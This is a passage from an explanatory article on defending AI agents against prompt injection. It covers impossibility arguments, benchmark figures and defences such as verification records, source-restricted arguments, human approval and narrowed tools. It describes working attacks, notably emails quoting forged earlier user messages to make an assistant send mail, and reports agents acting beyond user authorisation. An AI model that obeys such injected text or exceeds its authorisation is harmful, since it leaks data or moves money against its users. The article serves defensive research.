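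The same caution applies to the 1.3% attack success rate. The people who assigned the labels knew which fields the attackers controlled, and an operator may not. An agent that seldom reaches the step of issuing a refund also has few chances to issue a wrong one. As a rough comparison, CaMeL allowed one successful attack for about every 11 tasks completed under attack, while having no defence allowed one for every five. CaMeL still does better on this measure, but by much less than the success rates of 1.3% with it and 17.0% with no defence suggest.

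### The argument that some attacks must succeed

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. Applied to the supply contract, the argument goes as follows:

1. Whether the assistant should mail the contract depends on the circumstances. It should if the manager approved the transfer last week, and otherwise it shouldn't.
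2. An attacker can write an email that describes the circumstances in which mailing it would be proper.
3. If the assistant can't check the description, a false one looks the same as a true one.
4. The assistant must therefore treat them alike. If it accepts such claims, the attacker gets the contract. If it rejects them, it also refuses when the manager really did approve.

A second version of the argument works without a false approval. Even if the assistant correctly understands who is asking and what the manager has delegated, it may still have to judge whether an action serves the manager's interests. For example, an email might warn that an important client will leave unless someone confirms a meeting today. Confirming may be the right thing to do, unless the warning is false and is itself the attack.

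The main text presents this informally, and an appendix proves a narrower result. Let *o* be everything the assistant can observe when it decides, including the results of any checks, and let *p* be the probability that it mails the contract after observing *o*. Suppose *o* is identical whether the approval is genuine or invented. Then

P(mails it | approval invented) + P(withholds it | approval genuine) = p + (1 − p) = 1

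At least one of these error rates must be 50% or more. If the assistant always makes the same decision on the same observation, one of them is 100%.

The proof is correct, and it is very short because it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two situations look identical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they haven't proved that every deployment has such a pair. They expect these pairs to become more common as agents become more autonomous, which is a reasonable prediction but not part of the theorem.

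The two errors can also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose that 99 of every 100 emailed approvals are genuine. Refusing all of them is still the better policy if losing a contract to an outsider does more than 99 times as much harm as delaying a legitimate transfer. For a routine acknowledgement, accepting emailed approvals would probably be better.

### How far the experiments support it

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attacked an email assistant running on the same model. The user had asked only for something like a summary, and the attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email. In each of 150 scenarios, the attacker had three series of up to 15 attempts, with feedback from a judging model after each attempt. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unoptimised emails from the earlier paired-email test.

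The most common trick was to quote a forged earlier message from the user in the email. The assistant had treated a plain claim of permission as the sender's own assertion, but it treated the forged quotation as an instruction from its user. The best of these emails also worked on other models without changes. Of those emails, 92.6% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4.

This is strong evidence that models are bad at judging where a permission came from. It is weaker evidence for the impossibility argument, because the two situations weren't identical to the software. The user's real instructions arrived in one part of the input and the forged quotation in another, inside an outsider's email. A provenance label would distinguish them, but a policy that relied on it would also ignore the user's genuine messages when someone forwarded them.

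The conditions also favoured the attacker, which could read the assistant's instructions. Those instructions required the assistant to send mail without asking the user whenever it judged a reply appropriate. The emails in the published examples are requests for routine confirmations, and a model might be more careful with a contract.

A second version of the attack was supposed to use only persuasion, such as warnings about the harm that delay would cause. It rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded in 79.0% of scenarios on GPT-5.2. Some of the successful emails broke the rules by claiming that the user had agreed, so the figure is only a rough guide to how well persuasion alone works.

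Two further experiments, both described earlier, involved no deception. One used 300 scenarios covering email, programming, project management and finance. Models in that experiment carried out fewer requests outside a sender's authority after seeing some legitimate requests. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 32.2% to 24.2%, a much smaller improvement than Claude Sonnet 4.6's. All the models still carried out more than 90% of legitimate requests, so the history helped them distinguish the two kinds rather than just making them more cautious. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who influences the early requests could exploit this effect, but they didn't test such an attack.

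In the other experiment, permission for one request in a message carried over to a second request in up to 65% of cases, and an explicit limit from the user prevented most of this. These failures are serious, but they come from unclear instructions and poor judgement, not from a conflict that no policy could resolve.

### Checking the claim

The theorem doesn't apply to a claim the assistant can check against something the attacker doesn't control. For example, if the company keeps a register of approvals, the assistant can detect an invented approval because it won't be in the register.

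Every case in the Amazon benchmark has an answer of this kind, either in the user's request or in a record or policy the agent can read. The models still fell for 17.0% of the attacks. These failures were avoidable, and they show that an agent with access to the right record won't necessarily use it.

Telling the model which sources outrank others made attacks less successful. A prompt that named the authoritative sources in each workplace lowered the attack success rate to 8.9%, with 99.3% success on benign tasks. A generic prompt that ranked the operator's settings above the user and the user above tool results lowered the attack success rate only to 12.8%. Zhang and colleagues left both prompts out of their main comparison because the prompts contain the principles used to build the cases, so the results may be too optimistic for other deployments.

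A stricter design could have the refund tool read the amount from the order record and ignore any figure the model supplies. This is less flexible, because a manager who wants to give an unhappy customer an extra $50 would need another way to do it.

Someone also has to keep a record for every kind of claim that matters. If the manager approved the contract in the corridor, the register will be wrong until somebody updates it, and the assistant will refuse a legitimate request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian add that each verification method covers only some claims, while an attacker can keep inventing new ones. This is a bigger problem for a general office assistant than for a refund desk, where only a few facts can change the outcome.

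### Letting only the right source set each value

Zhang and colleagues recommend accepting each consequential argument only from a source entitled to set it. The buyer may then state why they want a refund, but the amount can come only from the order record, so there is no need to judge whether the buyer is lying.

AuthGraph already works roughly this way and did well in the tests described earlier, though it used 4.2 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The Amazon researchers didn't test it, so its performance against task tampering is unknown. It should catch an inflated amount copied from the buyer's evidence if its plan names the order record as the source.

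The camera dispute would be harder because the harmful value is the decision to deny the refund, which the agent infers from the evidence rather than copies. AuthGraph relies on a language model to judge whether inferred values follow from the permitted source. An email or report is harder still, because it legitimately draws on many sources and no single source should determine its content.

The method also fails if an attacker corrupts the entitled source. If the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says, that document becomes an entitled source for the actions it lists.

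### Asking the user

The manager knows whether they approved the contract, so the assistant could ask. The difficulty is that people stop reading such requests.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from the experiment described earlier, in which paid testers reviewed dangerous commands planted among ordinary ones. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

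Anthropic published these figures to support its own automatic alternative. The testers also had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, a rate of 5% is very low. A tampered refund would probably be harder to spot than a dangerous command, because it uses the expected tool and $1,074.99 is a plausible amount.

Asking users for approval less often should help. Kolluri and colleagues measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that an agent can finish without any approval. With o3-mini, the share was 24.3% when every consequential action needed approval and 59.1% for Prudentia, their agent that uses provenance labels and plans around the policies. Prudentia needed up to 2.9 times fewer approvals in total. But they assumed that the user would stop every attack, which is hard to believe given the evidence from Claude Code. They also don't settle how to design approval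 requests that an attacker can't make misleading, though they suggest showing where the data came from.

People may review larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests, though some of those rejections are surely about how to write the software, not safety. For the refund, the most useful request would show the proposed amount next to the one in the order record, but an operator who can show both amounts could also have software compare them.

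An operator can at least find out whether its reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing them by planting harmless but materially wrong proposals among the real ones and blocking the planted proposals before they take effect. It also recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If approval has become a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than its policy states.

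Having a model approve actions avoids the fatigue of human approval, but the model can still approve actions the user didn't authorise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the automatic approver missed 17% of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

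This approver reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, so injected text can't influence it directly. But it also can't check a refund against the order record, so a refund based on a buyer's false amount would probably look like any other.

### Giving the agent less to do

An operator can also narrow the deployment until few false claims could do much harm. How much this reduces success on benign tasks depends on how predictable the work is. In Wang and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, selecting a small set of tools before each task reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 40% to 6%, while benign task success fell from 79% to 66%. On AgentDyn, where agents often discover the next step as they work, attack success fell from 39% to 8% and benign task success fell from 53% to 5%.

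Narrow limits also need maintenance. Anthropic describes sandboxing its coding agent as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation.

Limiting the values a tool accepts can be less disruptive than removing the tool. If the refund tool never pays more than the customer originally paid, a buyer can't use a false policy to get $175 for a repair on top of a full refund. The cap wouldn't help the camera's buyer, who loses money because the agent refuses a refund.

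Narrowing the assistant's tools would not keep the late deliveries in the summary either. A supplier's false statement that the manager already knows about them is a claim about the world, and the assistant can act on it just by reading the mail and writing a summary. The manager could ask for a list of every late delivery, including those already known, so that the assistant would have no reason to leave any out. Catching an omission that happens anyway requires comparing the summary with the company's own delivery records.
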